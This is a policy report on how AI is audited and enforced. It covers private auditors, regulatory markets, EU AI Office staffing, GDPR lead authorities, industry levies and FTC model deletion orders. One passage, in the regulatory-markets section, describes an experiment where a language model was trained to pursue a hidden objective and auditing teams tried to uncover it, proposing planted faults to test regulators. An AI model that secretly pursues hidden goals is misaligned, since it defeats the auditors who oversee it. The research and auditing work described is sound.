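| | New York bias audits | EU notified bodies | Facebook's assessor since 2020 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | Employer or vendor | Provider, from an approved list | Facebook, with FTC approval | The AI company |
| What the checker may see | Whatever the employer and vendor supply | Documents, data and, if necessary, the model | Evidence the assessor gathers independently | Not specified |
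| Who receives the findings | The public, in summary | The provider; authorities learn of refusals | The FTC and a board committee | A board committee |
| Who checks the checker | Nobody routinely | A national authority | The FTC | Not specified |
| If the company does not cooperate | Small daily fines | No certificate, so no lawful sale | Court action and penalties | No penalty |

The commitments do not stop a company from hiring an auditor that already earns millions from it for other work, and they do not require companies to publish the results. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing. According to Mascellino, Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop advanced models, did not sign.

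Even so, the accord may make later regulation easier. A company that has paid for an audit will find it hard to argue that audits are impossible, and the text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If a company advertised a clean audit that its auditor had not given, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. The simplest improvement would be for each company to publish its auditor's name, fee and terms of access in January, since none of these would reveal a trade secret.

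### Regulatory markets

In all these schemes, somebody other than the auditor writes the rules. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would delegate part of that task too. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that governments decide what results they want and let private regulators compete to find the best way of securing them. It would work in four steps:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents for self-driving cars.
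2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve it.
3. Every company in the industry must buy the services of a licensed regulator, which sets detailed requirements, inspects the company and can penalise it.
4. The government measures the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients fall short.

One regulator might require cars to pass a million simulated journeys, while another might monitor every car on the road and order changes within hours. If both kept accidents below the limit, car makers could choose the cheaper or more convenient one. Private regulators could also pay engineers more than a ministry can and replace an outdated test without waiting for parliament. Hadfield considers this especially valuable for frontier AI.

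One danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark argue that capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises, is no more likely under their scheme than with public agencies. A private regulator that attracted clients by being lenient would miss its targets and lose its licence, and with it the income from all its clients.

Public regulators can be captured, and some have competed for customers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks could choose between several federal supervisors, which were funded largely by fees from the banks they supervised. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being more lenient. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress later abolished the office. The case supports Hadfield and Clark's point that public ownership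 doesn't protect a regulator from capture. It also suggests that the danger comes from letting regulated companies choose which regulator gets their fees, a central feature of Hadfield and Clark's proposal.

Credit rating agencies show how badly private oversight can fail when the overseer has a conflict of interest. The agencies had official recognition, but the banks whose securities they rated paid their fees. The US government's inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

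Whether the threat of losing a licence prevents this depends on how quickly leniency shows up in the results. Suppose a private regulator makes a profit of €2 million a year and values its licence at €20 million. By relaxing its inspections, it could attract new clients worth another €1 million a year. If q is the chance that the government notices in any one year and withdraws the licence, leniency does not pay when

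q × €20 million > €1 million,

that is, when q is above 5%. For self-driving cars this should be achievable, because crashes are frequent enough for a government to compare regulators every few months. For catastrophes caused by frontier models it is much harder. If a lenient regulator's clients caused a visible disaster only once in fifty years, q would be 2% and the expected loss €400,000 a year, well below the profit. The regulator could look excellent for decades.

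The government would therefore need to test the regulators directly instead of waiting for disasters, much as the researchers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. It could adapt a 2025 experiment in which researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its parameters or training data, failed. A government could give each licensed regulator a model with a planted fault and suspend any that missed it. It would need a public laboratory able to plant convincing faults, so it would have to keep some technical expertise of its own.

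Private regulators of frontier AI would also have very few potential clients. If six developers shared three regulators, each regulator would depend on about two customers and have a strong reason not to offend either. The government might hesitate to withdraw a licence if the other two regulators lacked the staff to take over. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large accounting firms remained, and officials have worried ever since about losing another. Assigning developers to regulators, or having them pay into a common fund, would reduce the pressure to be lenient. It would also remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, though regulators could still compete for licences.

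Regulatory markets therefore look most promising where harm is frequent, measurable and spread over many companies. Hiring tools, medical chatbots and delivery robots fit that description better than frontier models, where supporters most often recommend using regulatory markets.

### State bills for independent verifiers

California's legislature considered a scheme of this kind in 2025. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer would have had some protection against lawsuits if its model injured someone or damaged property. Supporters saw this as a way to reward safety without ordering companies to do anything.

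This legal protection also makes lenient certifiers more attractive to developers. A developer that expects to be sued will pay well for a certificate that protects it, while people who might be injured have no say in who issues it. A safer version would withdraw the protection if the developer had misled its certifier, and would make a careless certifier share the cost of the damage. The bill did not pass in 2025.

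Proposals to make audits compulsory also failed. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, mainly because it applied to models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them. A 2025 draft of SB 53 contained a similar duty that would have started in 2030, but legislators removed it before passing the bill. Developers now only have to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, and a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

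States may soon lose the chance to try again to require audits. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) analyses OpenAI's June 2026 plan for Congress to write the main state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, into federal law and bar states from making their own. The plan would also strengthen the federal government's AI testing centre. A single national rule would spare developers from dealing with several sets of auditors. But SB 53's audit requirement has already been removed, so if Congress copied the law as it stands, the federal law would not require audits and states could not add them.

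## Public authorities: staff, money and division of work

Private auditing still requires public officials to approve the auditors, read their findings, open a case when a company ignores those findings and defend the decision in court. Few officials do this work for AI, and many of those who do also enforce other laws.

### How many people the AI Office has

Reports in 2026 gave the number of staff enforcing the EU's rules on general-purpose models as 36, about 40 and 71. They also mentioned 38 more who were expected to join. Most of these figures are right, but they count different things.

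The fullest breakdown of the AI Office's staff is in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). A Commission official said the Office has 145 people, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The other four units deal with robotics, innovation policy, health and AI for social purposes (data.europa.eu, *The European AI Office*), so about half the Office has no enforcement job.

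| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 145 | Everyone in the AI Office |
| 71 or 72 | The compliance and safety units together |
| 38, "about 40" or "over 40" | The safety unit |
| 36 | Probably the safety unit, counted at another time |
| 38 additional | Posts the Commission has requested |

Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds. Stan gave a figure of 36 for the "evaluation unit", presumably the same team. Vacancies and contractors could easily explain a difference this small.

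Soares reports that the 38 additional posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget, although ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described the new staff as if they were already joining. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that about 40 positions are expected to open during 2027.

In the financial statement for its November 2025 Omnibus proposal, the Commission estimated that new duties to supervise AI systems would need 38 extra full-time staff, plus 15 moved from other work. Because the extra staff would take on these new duties, the people who supervise general-purpose models might get little relief.

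As a hypothetical example, if half of the 72 people answer complaints, write guidance and talk to providers, and a full investigation occupies eight people for a year, the Office can run four investigations at once. That may be enough for the handful of companies with the most capable models, but it leaves almost nobody to check the other companies.

Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has asked for more than 200 people to work on the rules. Eight think tanks want 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The Omnibus now provides that the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but only subject to the ordinary budget procedure, so it does not guarantee any posts.

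### What other agencies have

The UK's AI Security Institute employed about 250 people in August 2025, including about 90 technical staff, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The institute has the largest specialist team in the table below, but it cannot issue fines. It started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million.

| Authority | Staff and money | What they have to cover |
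|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 145 staff; €46.5 million at the start | AI law, research and industrial policy |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250 staff (2025); about £66 million a year | Testing and research on advanced AI |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million for its predecessor (2024) | Testing and voluntary standards |
| US Federal Trade Commission | About 1,100 staff and $383.6 million requested for 2026 | Competition and consumer protection across most of the economy |
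| Irish Data Protection Commission | About 250 staff; €28 million (2024) | Data protection, including many of the largest technology companies |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | About 1,000 staff; roughly £70 million a year from fees | Data protection and freedom of information |

The FTC had about 1,315 staff at the start of its 2025 financial year, and its leadership planned to cut that to 1,100. It had around 1,700 in 1980, before online shopping existed. Only a small fraction of its staff are technologists, and the agency that sent the 50-page demands to OpenAI and Anthropic also reviews mergers and pursues telephone fraud.

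### Eight contact points and 2,000 authorities

National authorities, rather than the AI Office, oversee most AI systems. Each EU country needs a market surveillance authority to check systems on sale and a notifying authority to approve notified bodies. By 17 June 2026, ten months after the deadline, nine of the 27 countries had named both, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. Another twelve had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities. Six had none of these: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

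The Institute's count of nine countries is not directly comparable with the count of eight in March. The earlier figure came from the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, which lists only each country's single point of contact. The Commission marked three of its eight names as awaiting a final national decision and left Denmark and Finland blank, although both had already passed laws. Only five countries appear in both counts.

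By contrast, *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, adds up the bodies that already police financial services and 38 categories of product, from toys and lifts to fireworks. If one of these products contains AI, its usual inspector may have to apply the AI Act. The total, which includes the Greek recycling agency, averages about 74 bodies per country. Another 208 bodies protect fundamental rights and can ask for documents.

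A country can therefore have dozens of potential AI inspectors but no official whom a Danish or Spanish colleague can call about a case. CMS worries mainly that 2,000 authorities will each interpret the Act differently. Most authorities will probably see very few AI cases, so a more immediate problem is that a lift inspector who gets one may have nobody to ask for advice.

### One authority or many

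Cyprus has given all three national roles to its Commissioner of Communications, who approves the assessors, checks the products and acts as contact point. Finland has spread the work among existing regulators, including those for energy, transport and medicines. Its transport and communications agency, Traficom, is the contact point, and four bodies share the task of approving assessors.

If a hospital's AI system misreads heart scans in Finland, the case can go to officials who have spent years investigating medical equipment and know what to ask the hospital, though they may know nothing about machine learning. In Cyprus, complainants have one obvious place to go, and AI expertise stays in one office, but that small office must understand fields as different as medicine and banking. It also polices products certified by assessors it approved, so it could be slow to admit that one of them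 was careless.

The Finnish model makes more sense for large countries, provided that one body keeps a team of engineers whom the others can borrow. Ireland comes close to this arrangement, having named 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities and planned a national AI office to coordinate them. In a country with only two or three suitable engineers, splitting them among ministries would be a mistake.

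### The GDPR's lead authorities

Data protection law has tested the same choice between central and local enforcement across borders for eight years. Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, a complaint about a multinational company goes through the lead authority, in the company's main EU country:

1. A person complains to her own national authority, which passes a cross-border case to the lead authority.
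2. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
3. They have four weeks to object.
4. If the lead authority rejects a serious objection, the European Data Protection Board, made up of all the national authorities, settles the dispute by a binding vote.

The company gets one decision instead of 27, and the lead authority is close enough to visit its offices. But Google, Meta, TikTok and many others have their European headquarters in Dublin. Much of Europe's data protection therefore depends on the Irish regulator, which has a budget of €28 million, and Ireland collects a great deal of tax from the same companies.

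On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, the Austrian campaign group noyb complained that Facebook and Instagram forced users to accept personalised advertising. The Irish authority's draft decision proposed fining Facebook between €28 million and €36 million. Other authorities objected, the Board required a tougher decision, and in January 2023 Ireland announced fines of €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram. The process for correcting a lenient lead authority worked, but users waited more than four and a half years for the decision.

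The procedural rules that apply from April 2027 normally limit investigations to 15 months, or 12 months for simple cases, and allow up to 12 extra months for the most complex. The lead authority will also have to share a summary of the main issues early, so that disagreements surface before it has written a full draft. On this timetable, noyb's complaint could have produced a decision by the end of 2020. But an authority that still has too few investigators might meet the deadline by closing difficult cases.

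The AI Act lets each national authority act against a system sold on its own territory, rather than relying on a lead authority. The authority must then tell the others, and if one of them or the Commission objects, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified. An authority can therefore act first, without waiting for the Irish regulator. The weakness is that several authorities could each spend months examining the same hiring tool.

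### Fines that nobody has collected

Ireland has imposed more than €4 billion in data protection fines since 2020. By the end of 2025 it had collected about €20 million, or half of one per cent. Collection is slow because Irish law requires a court to confirm each fine, and a company that appeals does not have to pay until the case ends. WhatsApp was still contesting a €225 million fine from 2021 more than four years later.

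Delay makes a fine cheaper even if the company eventually loses. Unless a court adds interest, a company that earns 5% a year on its money and pays a €1.2 billion fine five years late needs to set aside only

€1.2 billion ÷ 1.05⁵ ≈ €940 million

on the day of the decision. It has saved more than a fifth, which will cover a lot of lawyers.

Foreign companies without European assets can ignore a fine. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a face-recognition service. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million when Clearview did not comply, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. As far as is publicly known, the company has paid none of this €95.7 million. American courts generally refuse to enforce another government's penalties, so the Dutch authority said it would investigate whether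 it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable.

OpenAI and Google could not ignore European regulators as Clearview has, because both have customers, offices and bank accounts in Europe that they want to keep. Regulators' power under the AI Act to restrict a product's sale matters more to such companies than the size of the fine. Small foreign developers whose models reach Europeans through free downloads are the most likely to escape enforcement.

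### What the Omnibus moved to Brussels

The 2026 amendments moved some of the largest cases from national authorities to the AI Office. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Office has had exclusive power over two groups of AI systems since 2 August. The final text (Council of the European Union, 2026) defines these as systems built by the same company or corporate group as the general-purpose model they use, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The exceptions include regulated products, critical infrastructure, the courts, and some systems that police, border authorities and banks provide.

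| AI system | Who supervises its provider |
|---|---|
| A chatbot from the company that built the underlying model | AI Office |
| A start-up's hiring tool, built on that company's model | National authority; the AI Office supervises the model |
| The same hiring tool after the model's developer buys the start-up | AI Office |
| AI in a medical device | National authority |
| An AI system run by an EU institution | European Data Protection Supervisor |

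Organisations that only use an AI system stay under national supervision. If a French employer misuses a hiring tool made by OpenAI, the French regulator handles the employer's case and the European Commission handles OpenAI's. Neither can close its case until one of them establishes who was at fault.

The Commission argued that central enforcement would give companies one interpreter of the law and concentrate scarce expertise. It also said member states were struggling to find specialists. These are good reasons for supervising a chatbot and its model together, since a single test may reveal a fault in both. Marcelin notes that enforcement of the Act is still mainly national, which risks uneven results.

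National authorities lose some freedom to act. An authority that suspects a chatbot of breaking the Act must send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. The Office must also keep the authority's country informed of major developments. Four months is a long time if the chatbot is giving dangerous advice, though it is much shorter than noyb's wait.

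Central enforcement also brings decisions closer to politics. Data protection authorities must by law be independent, whereas the AI Office is part of the Commission, which negotiates with Washington on trade. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another digital law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. Commission officials have to worry about tariffs on a wide range of goods, whereas officials in Dublin may worry about local jobs.

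Even within the Commission, officials who obtain information under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, can use it to enforce the AI Act only if the company agrees, and the same applies in reverse. This affects ChatGPT, because the Commission has designated it a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes a proposal by the researcher Lena-Maria Böswald for the two enforcement teams to develop a common way of classifying risks, which they could do without exchanging confidential documents.

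### Hiring people who could earn more elsewhere

Transformer found AI Office jobs advertised at between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, lightly taxed, while leading AI companies pay some technical staff more than $1 million. Recruits must also be EU citizens and live in Brussels. Applicants wait several months for an answer, and some took other jobs in the meantime. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the European Commission had announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, by August 2026.

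The British institute recruits faster partly because its founders freed it from much of the usual civil service procedure. It can pay specialists more than ordinary officials and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. At least two people left the AI Office to join it in 2025. The EU could copy the pay supplement more easily than it could relax its own nationality rule, which applies across its institutions.

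Secondments avoid part of the problem, because a university researcher may accept a lower salary for two years if she can return to her post. American agencies can already borrow academics this way under a 1970 law. The Omnibus lets the AI Office appoint outside experts and investigators from national authorities, with those authorities' agreement. The Office should be much warier of borrowing staff from AI companies, since someone who expects to return to a company in a year has a reason to treat that company leniently.

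Countries can also share experts they could not afford to hire alone. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises both the AI Office and national authorities. A member state may have to pay for the panel's help, but the Omnibus set the rate at what the Commission pays. The AI Office also buys expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of contracts to help it assess risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Contractors can run tests, but a regulator that relies on them for all its expertise will not know when the tests are bad.

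### Levies and two American precedents

An agency that depends on an annual budget can lose staff just when its workload grows. A levy on the industry provides steadier funding. The UK's Information Commissioner charges organisations that handle personal data between £52 and £3,763 a year, depending on their size, and can therefore afford four times as many staff as its Irish counterpart.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, created after the Enron scandal to inspect audit firms, shows how to build an expert body almost from nothing. Congress made it a nonprofit corporation outside the civil service and gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) power to appoint its board and approve its budget. Listed companies and brokers pay for it, mostly in proportion to their size. The audit firms it inspects contribute very little, so it would lose no money by offending one of them.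 It had more than 900 staff in 2025, and its budget for 2026 is $362 million.

A levy protects an agency from a shortage of money, but not from political opposition. Freedom from civil service pay scales let the Board hire experienced accountants, but also made it an easy political target. Its chair earned about $673,000 in 2025, far more than the head of the SEC. That year the House of Representatives voted to abolish the Board, but the plan failed in the Senate. The SEC then cut the Board's 2026 budget by 9% and the chair's pay by about half.

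The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes rules for about 3,200 American brokerage firms, inspects them and can fine or expel them. It has around 4,000 employees, nearly as many as the SEC, and spends more than $1 billion a year, funded largely by fees on its members. The SEC approves its rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties.

FINRA does work that Congress would probably never have funded, and no single member is large enough to dictate what it does. But it has also missed serious fraud. Its own 2009 review found that staff had received credible warnings about the financier Allen Stanford years before his $7 billion fraud collapsed. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not use its fast-track procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An American regulatory market for AI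 would need similar government review, with enough staff to carry it out promptly.

A levy to fund the AI Office need not be large. For example, 200 enforcement staff at a full cost of €150,000 each would cost €30 million a year. If ten providers had a combined worldwide turnover of €300 billion, a levy of 0.01% would cover that. The Omnibus instead lets the Office recover its costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems. That is fair, but the Office has to pay investigators before it can win a case and recover the money.

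The Commission already charges very large online platforms for supervision under the Digital Services Act, up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income. The first round raised about €45 million. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the charges for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act, but it kept the charges in effect while the Commission corrected the mistake. The court did not reject the levy itself, so lawmakers could add one to the AI Act and include the formula in the Act.

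### Cooperation across borders

A regulator that cannot enter a foreign company's offices may be able to get help from a regulator in that company's country. The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 lets the FTC share confidential evidence with foreign agencies and investigate on their behalf. The FTC used the Act to work with Canadian and Australian authorities on the 2015 data breach at the dating site Ashley Madison. A European authority could in principle ask for similar help with an American AI company, if the company's conduct resembled something the FTC could pursue. The Act expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

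Testing institutes cooperate more easily because they share methods rather than evidence against a named company. Nine countries, including the UK and the US, set up a network of these institutes with the EU in November 2024. Its members have run joint tests to find out why laboratories get different results from the same model. If they agree on a method, an authority in Slovenia could rely on a British result instead of building its own laboratory.

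Governments can use access to their markets to obtain cooperation when goodwill fails. For more than a decade, China refused to let the American audit board fully inspect audit firms there. In 2020 Congress threatened to stop trading in the shares of Chinese companies whose auditors the board could not inspect. About 200 companies could have lost their American listings, and in 2022 the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. The EU has similar leverage over AI companies that want European customers, but using it against American companies would have much more serious political consequences.

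### Regulators' own use of AI

A small staff can oversee more firms if they use software to choose what to read first. The SEC has used machine learning for years on the forms that investment advisers file. One program sorts the text by subject and tone, compares it with the results of past examinations, and ranks the advisers by risk. In 2017 Scott Bauguess, then a senior economist at the SEC, said that such methods were five times better than random selection at finding language that might merit a referral to investigators. He also stressed that they produced false alarms and could not replace human judgment.

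An AI authority could use the same approach to compare safety reports from different developers, group similar incidents, or find companies that claim an exemption in suspiciously similar words. But companies would adapt to this scrutiny. Sean Cao and colleagues found in 2023 that American firms whose filings are read more by software avoid words that software is likely to score as negative. A developer could use its own model to rewrite a safety report until it looked harmless.

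The risks to fairness are more serious. Michael Karanicolas examined them in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Software trained on old cases can repeat prejudices about whom to investigate, officials may defer to a score they do not understand, and people under investigation may be unable to challenge the score.

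This happened in American tax audits without anyone intending it. In 2023 Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the Internal Revenue Service audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it did not record race. Much of the gap came from how the agency chose whom to audit among people who claimed a tax credit for low-paid workers. Its software looked for returns likely to contain some error, even a small one. Selecting returns by the amount of unpaid tax would not have produced higher audit rates for Black taxpayers.

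AI regulators could make the same mistake with companies. Small firms file messier paperwork, so software that flags errors will send inspectors to them. The inspectors will find more errors there, which will become training data for the next version. The software will have little data on large companies whose lawyers write error-free reports.

Random checks are the best protection against breaches that the software overlooks. Suppose an authority can read 2,000 filings a year in depth, 2% of all filings reveal a breach, and filings selected by the software reveal breaches at five times that rate. If the software selects all 2,000, the authority finds 200 breaches. If the authority picks 200 of them at random instead, it finds 1,800 × 10% + 200 × 2% = 184. That is 8% fewer breaches, but the random sample can reveal ones the software would miss.

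The Administrative Conference adopted recommendations based on the report in December 2024. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and offer people a human review, and gave them a year to comply. These rules cover systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. An agency could argue that the rules don't cover a program that only ranks filings for a human to read, but the tax case shows how much harm can come from choosing whom to look at.

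### Whether strong agencies protect large firms

Critics object that a larger regulator means more paperwork, and that start-ups are less able than Google to afford the cost. Some evidence from the GDPR supports them. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found in 2022 that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that half as many new ones appeared. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% and that the market became more concentrated, to Google's advantage. The cut in suppliers had faded by the end of 2018, but a start-up that lost its customers that summer may have closed by then.

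These studies measured the effect of a new law, not the effect of a well-staffed authority. Firms facing a vague rule and a regulator too busy to explain it will hire lawyers or leave. A weak authority also has reason to pursue small firms over large ones, because a start-up usually settles while Meta can litigate for five years. For both reasons, underfunding the regulator may help the largest firms most.

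Experience with drug approval supports this reply. In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency had to meet review deadlines. The median approval time for new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001, according to government auditors. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, which suggests that some reviewers were rushing.

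Extra staff help innovation only if some of them answer companies' questions about the law. The Omnibus gives smaller companies priority in a planned EU "sandbox", where they can develop and test a system under the AI Office's supervision and learn what the law requires before selling it. The Commission expects to open the sandbox in 2028, after the rules for hiring and credit tools begin to apply.

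## Ordering a company to delete a model

A model deletion order requires a company to destroy a model it built from unlawfully obtained data or by unlawful conduct. The FTC first issued one in 2019 and has issued at least nine more since. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) found no court ruling, statute or agency guideline that sets out when the remedy is appropriate. The FTC also does not appear to have published a method for confirming that a company has deleted a model and all its copies.

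### Why deleting the data is not enough

A company that trains a model on unlawfully obtained data can delete the data and keep most of the benefit. A face-recognition model still recognises faces after its developer deletes the photographs. A model may also contain some of its training data. Wilf-Townsend cites researchers at Google who extracted more than 10,000 word-for-word training passages from ChatGPT. Even a model that never repeats its training data can harm people, for example by predicting a stranger's health or sexual orientation from patterns it learned in other people's records.

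In September 2019 the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, partly because Google could keep the value that the data had added to its prediction algorithm. Two months later the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete the data it had taken from Facebook users and any "algorithms or equations" that came even partly from that data.

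Model deletion became more useful to the FTC in 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled that the agency's main power to sue does not let it make companies repay past gains. Wilf-Townsend argues that the remedy survives this ruling because it takes no money from companies and only prevents future use. Margot Kaminski, who reviewed his article for Jotwell, suggests that FTC commissioners may have been building a replacement for the financial remedies they were losing.

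### The FTC's orders

The years in the table are those of the final orders.

| Company | Unlawful conduct alleged | What it had to destroy, besides data | How it had to show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Told Facebook users it would not collect identifying data, then did | Algorithms derived from the data | It had already shut down |
| Everalbum (2021) | Misled users of a photo app about face recognition and deletion | Models developed with users' face data | Sworn statement of deletion within 90 days |
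| WW/Kurbo (2022) | Collected children's data through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent | Models developed with the children's data | Sworn statement of deletion within 90 days |
| Ring (2023) | Gave staff and contractors wide access to customers' home videos | Models developed from older recordings, unless "technically infeasible" | Sworn compliance report |
| Edmodo (2023) | Collected pupils' data without proper parental consent | Models developed with that data | Sworn compliance report |
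| Rite Aid (2024) | Used face recognition in shops without reasonable safeguards | Models derived from customers' images | Yearly certificate from the chief executive |
| Avast (2024) | Sold browsing data after promising to block tracking | Models and software based on the data | Sworn compliance report |

FTC orders normally require a general compliance report after a year, sworn under penalty of perjury. The Everalbum and Kurbo orders also required a sworn statement about the deletion. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the term "Affected Work Product", which later orders reused, to the Everalbum settlement. The term covers any model that a company developed "in whole or in part" with the data in question.

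Most of these companies had already ended the product or practice at issue by the time the order arrived. Cambridge Analytica closed in 2018. Everalbum shut its photo app in 2020, and Edmodo closed its American service in 2022. Four years before its order, Avast had closed the subsidiary that sold the browsing data, and Rite Aid had stopped using face recognition in 2020. The orders are therefore little evidence of what would happen if an agency told a company to destroy a product that millions of people were using.

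The FTC did not use the remedy in every case where it could have. In 2023 it accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping children's voice recordings, which the company used to improve its Alexa assistant. Amazon could no longer use deleted recordings to train models, but it could keep the models it had already trained.

No company has fought a deletion order in court. Cambridge Analytica did not contest its order, and the others settled. A company could argue that the FTC has no power to order deletion, or that a court should weigh the harm deletion would do to the company and the public before requiring it.

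### Orders since 2024

In January 2025 the FTC finalised orders against two companies that trade in location data, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, which included the deletion of models. These seem to be the latest FTC orders to delete models. The agency's leadership changed that same month. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador called the deletion of data and algorithms one of the "more extreme measures", but said that all options were still on the table. The FTC still orders companies to delete data. Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026) describes such an order from June, after a breach that exposed the records of 10.1 million students.

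On the day Meador spoke, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that required no deletion. In 2014 OkCupid had given nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company, in breach of its own privacy policy. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of anything, but the company deleted the photos and told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models, which may have had no commercial value left twelve years after the transfer.

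Data protection authorities have also ordered companies to delete models. South Korea's authority found that the payment company Kakao Pay sent the data of about 40 million users to Alipay without proper consent (PIPC, 2025). Alipay used the data to build a model that predicted whether a customer of Apple's App Store would have enough money to pay. The authority fined Kakao Pay and Apple and ordered Alipay to destroy the model. It did not explain in its announcement how anyone would confirm the destruction. Kakao Pay challenged the sanctions against it, but a Seoul court ruled against it in June 2026, Edaily reported.

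The European Data Protection Board stated in December 2024 that national data protection authorities may order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data if less drastic measures are not enough. There seems to be no public case of a European authority ordering the deletion of a large language model on these grounds.

### The Rite Aid order, step by step

From 2012 to 2020 Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC alleged that the company built a database of tens of thousands of images, many of them blurred, and did not test the system's accuracy before using it. Staff followed, searched and publicly accused customers because of false matches. Some alerts matched customers with images from shops thousands of miles away.

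The settlement required Rite Aid to do the following:

1. Stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years.
2. Delete the images it had collected for the system, and any algorithms or other products developed from them.
3. Tell third parties to delete the images and anything they had developed from them.
4. Certify its compliance. The chief executive had to send the FTC a certificate every year, in addition to the sworn report that FTC orders normally require.
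5. Pay for independent assessments of its information security.
6. Set up a monitoring programme before using a similar system again, as Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* explains, to identify risks such as racial bias.

The outside assessor in step 5 examined how Rite Aid protected personal information. As the FTC described the task, it did not include confirming that the models were gone. The FTC relied mainly on the company's own statement that it had deleted them, backed by penalties for lying. An executive could sign the certificate in good faith and still be wrong, for instance if a supplier had kept a backup without Rite Aid's knowledge.

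Step 3 depends on the companies that received Rite Aid's images. They had not signed the settlement, so Rite Aid could pass on the instruction but could not force them to obey. Rite Aid had also bought the software that produced the false matches from two suppliers. The order did not stop a supplier from selling that software to other shops unless the supplier had used Rite Aid's images to develop it.

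Rite Aid was already bankrupt when it settled, and it closed its last shops in October 2025. A duty to file yearly certificates is of little use when the company has no business and few staff left to search its files.

### What one order can reach

Suppose a developer trains a large language model on 10 trillion tokens of text. Five billion of those tokens, or 0.05%, come from messages the developer copied from a children's homework app without parental consent. The developer then fine-tunes this base model (trains it further on a smaller set of examples) to make a tutor, a customer-service assistant and a coding assistant. A bank downloads the customer-service assistant and runs it on its own servers.

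| Item | Does the FTC's usual wording cover it? | Who can delete it? |
|---|---|---|
| The children's messages | Yes | The developer |
| The base model | Yes, because the messages were part of its training data | The developer |
| The tutor, customer-service and coding assistants | Yes, because the developer built them from the base model | The developer |
| The bank's copy | The developer can be told to request its deletion | The bank |

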